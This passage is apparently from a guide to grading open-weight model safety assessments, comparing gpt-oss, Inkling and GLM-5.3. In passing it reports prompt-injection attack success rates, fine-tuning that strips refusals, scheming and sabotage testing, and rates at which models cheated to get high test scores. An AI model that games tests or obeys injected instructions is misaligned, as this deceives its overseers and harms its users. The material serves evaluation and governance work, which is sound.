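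Newer proposals for open-weight documents concentrate on tampering. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a checklist on which a developer would report whether its tests confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards, and how little extra training is enough to weaken them. Answers would be useful, since nine of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' review did not answer these questions. The checklist also includes a comparison with the base model the developer started from. This can show whether later training made the model less safe, but a rater would still need a comparison with other developers' models to judge marginal risk.

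### What a developer published and what it did

In all of these reviews, the reviewers can see what a developer published but not everything it did. Casper and colleagues give three possible reasons for the gaps they found: developers don't use the safeguards, they use them without writing about them, or effective methods don't exist yet. Reviewers can't tell from the documents alone which is right.

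An outside reviewer can learn more than the paper discloses. With gpt-oss, METR learned of OpenAI's unpublished biology thresholds only because it could ask follow-up questions. OpenAI also reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, which nobody could have worked out from the paper alone.

A rater should describe missing work as "not reported", since "not done" is usually a guess. The developer still shouldn't get credit for it, because a business deciding whether to use the model can't rely on an analysis it hasn't seen. If the developer has to keep details secret, an outside reviewer can check them and publish a statement.

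Reviewers who only read documents can also overrate a developer, since a developer can clearly describe a test that it ran badly. Independent testing partly solves this problem. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan tests models on 17 benchmarks and publishes the results. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time.

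This result matters to a company that plans to host the Nvidia model, but it isn't an estimate of marginal risk. A prompt injection harms the person using the model, whereas most marginal-risk assessments concern users who want to do harm. Bad results also weren't limited to open models. On a test of cheating to get a high score, two of the worst rates iAfrica reports were 62.8% for Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

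Outsiders can check open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones because they can download the exact version that the developer released and tamper with it, so they can run many of the tests that the developer left out. But they usually get the weights at the same time as everyone else, so their results can only inform the next release. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends keeping the tested version fixed, using attack procedures that others can repeat, and reporting a model's behaviour separately from how open it is. It also acknowledges that companies disclose different amounts about open and closed models.

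## Scoring an assessment and recognising boilerplate

None of the three groups of reviewers graded a developer's whole case that its release adds little risk. After working through the five questions, a rater can grade that case by scoring each one from 0 to 3. The scale below is this reference's own. No standards body has endorsed it, and nobody has tried it on more than a handful of documents.

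### A scale from 0 to 3

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Names no harm, or leaves out a main one without a reason | Names the main kinds of harm, but no attacker | Describes the attacker's skill and resources, but not every step or defence | Gives the actor, resources, steps, defences and scale for each main harm |
| Existing models | No comparison, or only on general ability or refusals | Claims a comparison on dangerous abilities without names or figures, or gives figures for only some main harms | Names the comparators and gives figures for each main harm it tested, with differences in testing disclosed | Uses the strongest models people could download at release, with equal elicitation |
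| People without AI | No comparison | Experts' scores only, or a comparison for only some main harms | A suitable baseline for each main harm, or an open statement that uplift is unknown and why the release is still justified | Results for people like the assumed attacker, with and without this model or a comparable one |
| Uncertainty | No mention | General caveats or details of the test set-up, but no ranges | Ranges for the main comparisons, and the known weaknesses of the tests | Covers all four sources of uncertainty, and the conclusion is no stronger than they allow |
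| Withholding conditions | None, or a general promise to be responsible | A named danger level, but no threshold that an outsider can check | A test and a threshold, set before testing, with some other parts missing | All five parts of a testable condition, with an absolute limit as well as a marginal one |

The "main harms" are those the rater has already judged relevant based on the model's inputs, outputs and tools. A document that falls between two levels gets the lower one.

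The rater should write a short reason for every score, so that the developer can dispute a particular point and not just the grade. Reed and colleagues did this. They also made partial credit depend on a fixed list of minimum elements, which stops a rater from rewarding a document just for seeming thorough.

A score rates the developer's published argument, not how dangerous the model is. A harmless model can score 0 on everything if its developer publishes nothing, and documenting a model's dangers can earn it a good score.

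### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, published the weights of Inkling, its first open-weight model, on 15 July 2026. The model takes text, images and audio as input and produces text. According to its launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), it is not the strongest model available, open or closed, but makes a good base for others to customise.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) came out with the weights and has four paragraphs on safety. The company's fuller account, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, followed on 31 July, 16 days after the weights. It also covers a smaller model, Inkling-Small, whose weights came out on 30 July.

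The company mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's image and audio handling, accessibility or ease of customisation could make an existing harmful ability easier to use. The second question covers the risk that a convenient model attracts new attackers. Wallace and colleagues didn't estimate that risk for gpt-oss.

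The internal tests had three parts:

- *Dangerous fields.* The company tested what the models knew about CBRN weapons and hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings.
- *General misuse.* It made direct requests for harmful content and looked for harmful behaviour when the models were using tools.
- *Text, images and audio.* It gave the models harmful prompts in 17 languages, along with harmless prompts that looked similar.

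The company reports that both models' results were "in line with other open-weight models" in all three parts.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Breaches of the company's rules for how the model should behave |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, in areas such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous CBRN and hacking abilities |
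| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and awareness of being in a test |

Thinking Machines summarises all four sets of findings in one sentence. It reports that the testers either found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or, "where relevant", did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. It doesn't specify which tester found which. For CBRN and hacking, only the first finding would be reassuring, because an attacker can remove the safeguards.

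The company then fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and reran its tests of dangerous abilities. It found that the fine-tuned versions gave no "new uplift" and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

It describes this as a study of worst-case capabilities but mentions only the removal of refusals, not the kind of specialist training OpenAI added for gpt-oss. The omission matters more for Inkling than for most models because the company promotes Inkling as a base for specialist training and runs a service, Tinker, where customers can do that training.

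Thinking Machines concluded that the release was "not likely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose."

### The numbers it published

Neither the card nor the later post gives a score for any dangerous ability. The only safety figures are in the model cards and come from two benchmarks, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT, which test how models respond to harmful requests. FORTRESS also includes harmless requests, to catch models that refuse too much. Higher scores are better.

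| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small | Five other open models in Inkling's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, harmful requests | 78.0% | 71.6% | 36.0% to 77.6% |
| FORTRESS, harmless requests | 95.9% | 96.9% | 90.0% to 98.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.5% to 99.8% |

Inkling did slightly better than all five open models on the harmful FORTRESS requests. But the only safety results Thinking Machines published in numbers measure refusals, which the company says can't be a durable safeguard in an open-weight model.

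The general benchmarks give the conclusion some indirect support. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which people could already download, scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, while Inkling scored 63.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GLM-5.2 led 40.1% to 29.7%. If dangerous ability rises with general ability, Inkling probably added little risk. However, Thinking Machines argues in the same post that some dangerous abilities don't follow automatically from general intelligence, because they depend on specific documents in the training data. If that is right, general benchmarks can't replace tests of those abilities.

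Inkling may have added most in audio. None of the five other open models in its card has an audio score, but Thinking Machines' later *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives scores for one, MiMo V2.5. Inkling scored 56.6% on Audio MC and MiMo scored 30.4%, though the gaps on the other two audio tests were only about 4 and 5 points. A model that can follow speech might help someone automate telephone scams, although Inkling produces only text, so the scammer would need other software for the voice. The company says it considered this kind of risk, but it doesn't name the open models it compared with Inkling on harmful audio prompts.

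The claim about accessibility has a similar gap. Thinking Machines argues that neither model meaningfully broadens access to dangerous abilities, because people can already download models that are at least as strong. But access also depends on cost, and a compressed version of Inkling-Small runs on one high-end Nvidia B300 processor, whereas Inkling needs four. Inkling-Small's card has some evidence that would have helped the company's case. It shows that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of about the same size, ties with Inkling-Small on a general index of ability. The company could have made the same comparison for hacking.

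### Stop conditions still to be written

Thinking Machines describes its post as a high-level framework and "not a complete release standard". The company had not yet settled what evidence should justify wider access to a model, how uncertainty should affect that decision, which changes in capability or accessibility should pause a release, or how to measure whether society is ready. It planned to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Inkling's weights were already public, so readers cannot know what result would have kept them private.

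Thinking Machines handled its next model more cautiously. According to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the model launched on 5 November with closed weights, and customers could use it only through Tinker. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished. This gave it a period in which it could monitor users, which it never had with Inkling. But it announced the release week before the test results were in, as Z.AI had done with GLM-5.3, and a planned date doesn't specify which results would lead the company to withhold the weights.

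### Five tests for boilerplate

Boilerplate is text that would read the same whatever the model or the test results. It is easy to miss because each sentence can be true and sound careful.

One test for boilerplate is to replace the model's name with another model's. If the passage still works, it probably contains little evidence about the original model. For example, the safety section of Thinking Machines' card for Inkling-Small matches Inkling's word for word, except for the model's name, which is changed in all four places.

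The two models are not interchangeable, though. Inkling-Small did worse on harmful FORTRESS requests and needs much less hardware, yet it scored slightly higher than Inkling on graduate-level science questions (89.5% against 87.2%). Thinking Machines also tested it for longer and was still doing so when it launched the larger model, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Inkling* (2026). The text does not reflect the two extra weeks of work.

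Some repetition is harmless. A developer that tests two models in the same way can describe its methods in the same words, but it should report the results separately.

The rater underlines the assessment's conclusion and looks for the figure that supports it. For gpt-oss, a reader can trace "small marginal risk" to scores on named biology tests. Inkling's claim of "no material uplift" leads only to "in line with other open-weight models", which is another conclusion.

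If Inkling had solved 20 percentage points more hacking tasks than any other open model, the claim of no material uplift would presumably have been false, so the claim has some content. But nobody outside the company knows whether a 5-point lead would have counted as material. The card's claim about the remaining risks is even weaker. It describes Inkling's occasional compliance with harmful requests as consistent with "any open-weight model", but the open models in the card scored from 36.0% to 77.6% on FORTRESS, so almost any score would have fitted that description.

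**Names and dates help distinguish an assessment from boilerplate.** "The open-weight ecosystem" is too vague to be a comparator, because it could mean the best open model or an average one. The safety section of Inkling's card has no numbers or dates, and the only other product it names is Llama Guard, a moderation tool. Elsewhere in the card, the company compares Inkling with five named open models on general benchmarks, so it evidently had comparators available.

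**Raters can look for bad news.** Thinking Machines deserves credit for admitting that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests phrased as role-play or indirect questions, but it doesn't report how often this happened. OpenAI's admission that filtering the biology data had no substantial effect on gpt-oss was more informative. If a document contains no bad news, a rater has reason to read the methods more closely, though the document may still be honest, since some models are poor at everything dangerous.

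Counting names and numbers is a quick first check, but irrelevant ones can easily inflate the count. The benchmark table in Inkling's card has more than 180 figures, none from a test of CBRN or hacking ability. A rater should count only the figures that bear on the conclusion.

### Three releases side by side

The third release here is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose model card has hacking scores but no findings from the safety evaluation.

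| Question | gpt-oss | Inkling | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Existing models | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| People without AI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Withholding conditions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's threat model described the attacker's skills and budget but gave little attention to the defences the attacker would face. Thinking Machines covered the main kinds of harm without describing an attacker. Z.AI's card has results for hacking but none for biology, which is a serious omission for such a capable model.

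*Existing models.* OpenAI named its comparators, gave their scores and disclosed that it had tested them less thoroughly than its own model. It falls short of a 3 partly because of that weaker testing and partly because it ran no other open model on the hacking tests. Inkling gets a 1 because Thinking Machines reports a comparison on several dangerous abilities but gives no figures. GLM-5.3 also gets a 1 because Z.AI gives figures only for hacking, though its card is more useful than Thinking Machines' to someone worried about that ability.

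*People without AI.* OpenAI had experts' scores in biology but no human baseline in hacking. The published material on the other two models has no comparison with people. Thinking Machines uses the word "uplift" but reports no test of how anyone performed with or without Inkling.

*Uncertainty.* OpenAI gives confidence intervals and lists the weaknesses of its tests, though its conclusion doesn't reflect all of them. Thinking Machines calls safety testing an "imperfect but essential proxy" but gives no ranges. Z.AI gets its point for explaining the test set-up.

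*Withholding conditions.* OpenAI named a danger level, High, but did not publish its thresholds for biology. Thinking Machines admitted that it had not written its stop conditions, and Z.AI published none. Thinking Machines gets no credit for this admission because a developer can write a withholding condition in an afternoon. A developer can earn a 2 for admitting that it doesn't know the uplift because measuring uplift can take a long and expensive trial.

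For the first 16 days, readers had only Inkling's model card, and a rater using it alone would give the same five scores. The later post describes the tests much more fully but supplies none of the details that the next level requires. Thinking Machines could probably raise its score for existing models to 2 by publishing the comparators and figures from the tests it has already done.

Going by these scores, readers have to take more on trust in Inkling's assessment than in gpt-oss's, but that doesn't mean Inkling was riskier to release. The company's conclusion may well be correct, given how far Inkling trailed GLM-5.2 on general benchmarks.

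### Adding up the scores, or taking the lowest

The totals out of 15 are 8 for gpt-oss, 3 for Inkling and 2 for GLM-5.3. Totals make assessments easy to rank, but they can be badly misleading. Suppose one document scores 3 on four questions and 0 on the one about existing models, while another scores 2 on all five. The first has the higher total, 12 against 10, but it never compares the new model with existing ones, so it can't support any claim about what the release adds to them.

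Using only the lowest score would avoid this problem, but developers would gain nothing from improving any part of a document except the weakest. Inkling and GLM-5.3 would both get 0, and so would a document that was excellent except for a missing withholding condition.

It is better to publish all five scores and to set a minimum only where a particular claim needs one. A claim of low marginal risk relative to existing models depends on the questions about threat models, existing models and uncertainty. It is reasonable to treat that claim as supported only if the document scores at least 2 on each. gpt-oss narrowly passes, and Inkling doesn't. A claim that the model gives people little help compared with having no AI also needs at least a 2 on the third question. The score for withholding conditions doesn't affect whether either claim is true, but it helps a reader judge whether the evidence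 could have changed the decision.

### Details withheld for security

Developers have good reasons to keep some biology questions private. Publishing them could help an attacker or spoil the test by letting later models learn the answers in training. But secrecy can leave readers with very little information about the test. Reed and colleagues give the example of a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Readers couldn't tell from the description whether the model had to recall facts or to plan, or how detailed its answers had to be. One sample question, with the sensitive words blanked out, would have shown much of this.

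As under STREAM, a rater can give credit for a hidden detail if an outside reviewer has publicly vouched for it. The reviewer's statement should specify what the reviewer saw and whether the developer could change the text. Without such a statement, the rater should score the document as it stands.

A careful developer can readily publish the names of the comparators, the number of questions, the width of an interval and the date of a threshold, because these details don't help anyone make a weapon.

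### Outside testers who don't publish

Inkling's assessment is more credible because it names four outside testers, and a company that misrepresented them would risk a public correction. But readers can see the testers' findings only in Thinking Machines' summary, so a rater should treat that summary as the company's own statement and give it no more credit than an internal test described in equal detail.

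A tester's own report can be much more useful than a developer's summary of the same work. SecureBio published results for a pre-release model and specified which of two versions it had tested and at what setting. It also concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained "a critical biosecurity consideration", which a developer might have phrased more mildly.

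If FAR.AI published its CBRN and hacking results for Inkling, with scores for named comparators, the rater should raise the score for existing models. The rater should also record the date, because people who downloaded the model in July didn't have those results.

### Short documents for weak models

Willison found Inkling's card much shorter than he expected from an American AI company. A short document isn't a fault in itself. The proportionality principle that Mougan and colleagues apply to testing also applies to writing, so a developer whose model is plainly behind the best open models shouldn't have to produce a 50-page report.

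The scale doesn't reward length. Here is an invented passage for a weak model:

> We considered criminals with basic programming skills and $10,000. After we removed its refusals, our model solved 22% of 200 hacking tasks. Model B, which anyone has been able to download since June, solved 41% with the same tools and its refusals also removed. The 95% interval for Model B's lead is 10 to 28 points. Before testing, we decided to keep the weights private if our model might be more than 3 points ahead.

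In under 80 words, the developer describes an attacker, names a comparator and gives its date, reports the uncertainty, and states a condition that could have stopped the release. The developer would still need to cover the other main harms and people working without AI. For a weak model, the developer could do much of this by reporting that the model failed simple tests of the steps that stop most attackers.

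However, the developer has to show that the model is weak, not just say so. Inkling's developer announced that the model was not the strongest, which is a reason to expect low marginal risk, but the model card would have been more convincing if it had included one hacking score for Inkling beside GLM-5.2's.

### Developers who write to the rubric

Once a scale is public, developers can write documents to fit it. This can be good, because a company that runs a missing comparison just to raise its score from 1 to 2 still gives readers the comparison.

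A score becomes a problem when a developer can earn it without doing the work. A company could promise to withhold any model that scores above 95 on a test where the best models score 40. It could compare its model with three others and leave out the strongest one available, or test for a harm that its model obviously can't cause. A rater can catch most of these tricks by checking whether the condition for withholding the model could plausibly have been met, and by listing the available open models before reading which ones the developer chose.

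Outsiders can also rerun a test on the published weights, so a score based on a document should be provisional until someone does. If the developer reported 22% and an independent tester using the same set-up gets 45%, the rater should lower the assessment's scores on existing models and uncertainty, however well the document reads.

### Checking that two raters agree

A scale is of little use if the scores depend on who applies it. At least two people should score each document separately and compare their results before discussing them, because raters agree more after they have talked.

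The percentage of matching answers exaggerates their agreement, because two people who guessed would sometimes match as well. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters split the five questions into 20 yes-or-no items, such as "Does the document name at least one comparator?", and give the same answer on 16. The observed agreement is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8. If each rater answered yes to half of the items, they would both say yes by chance on a quarter of them and both say no on another quarter, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5. Then:

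kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters' kappa of 0.6 means they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. That is decent for a first attempt but too low to rank two developers whose totals differ by a point.

The same 16 matches can also show no agreement beyond chance. Suppose each rater answered yes to 18 of the 20 items. The agreement expected by chance is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about −0.1. The raters agreed slightly less often than expected by chance because each marked two items no, and they never marked the same one. The same problem can occur with thin documents, where both raters answer no to nearly everything. High percentage agreement on very poor documents is therefore weak evidence that the scale works.

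Twenty items are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. The standard error in the first example is roughly √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.5, or 0.18, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.95. To find out whether the scale is reliable, raters need to try it on a dozen or more documents of varied quality. For the scores from 0 to 3, they can use weighted kappa, which treats scores of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0 and 3.

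Perfect agreement between two raters wouldn't prove that their scores were right, since both could be misled by the same confident adjective. Disagreements are often more useful. If one rater gives "comparable to existing open-weight models" a 0 and the other gives it a 1, they should first check how the scale describes those two scores. If they change the wording, they should rescore every earlier document.
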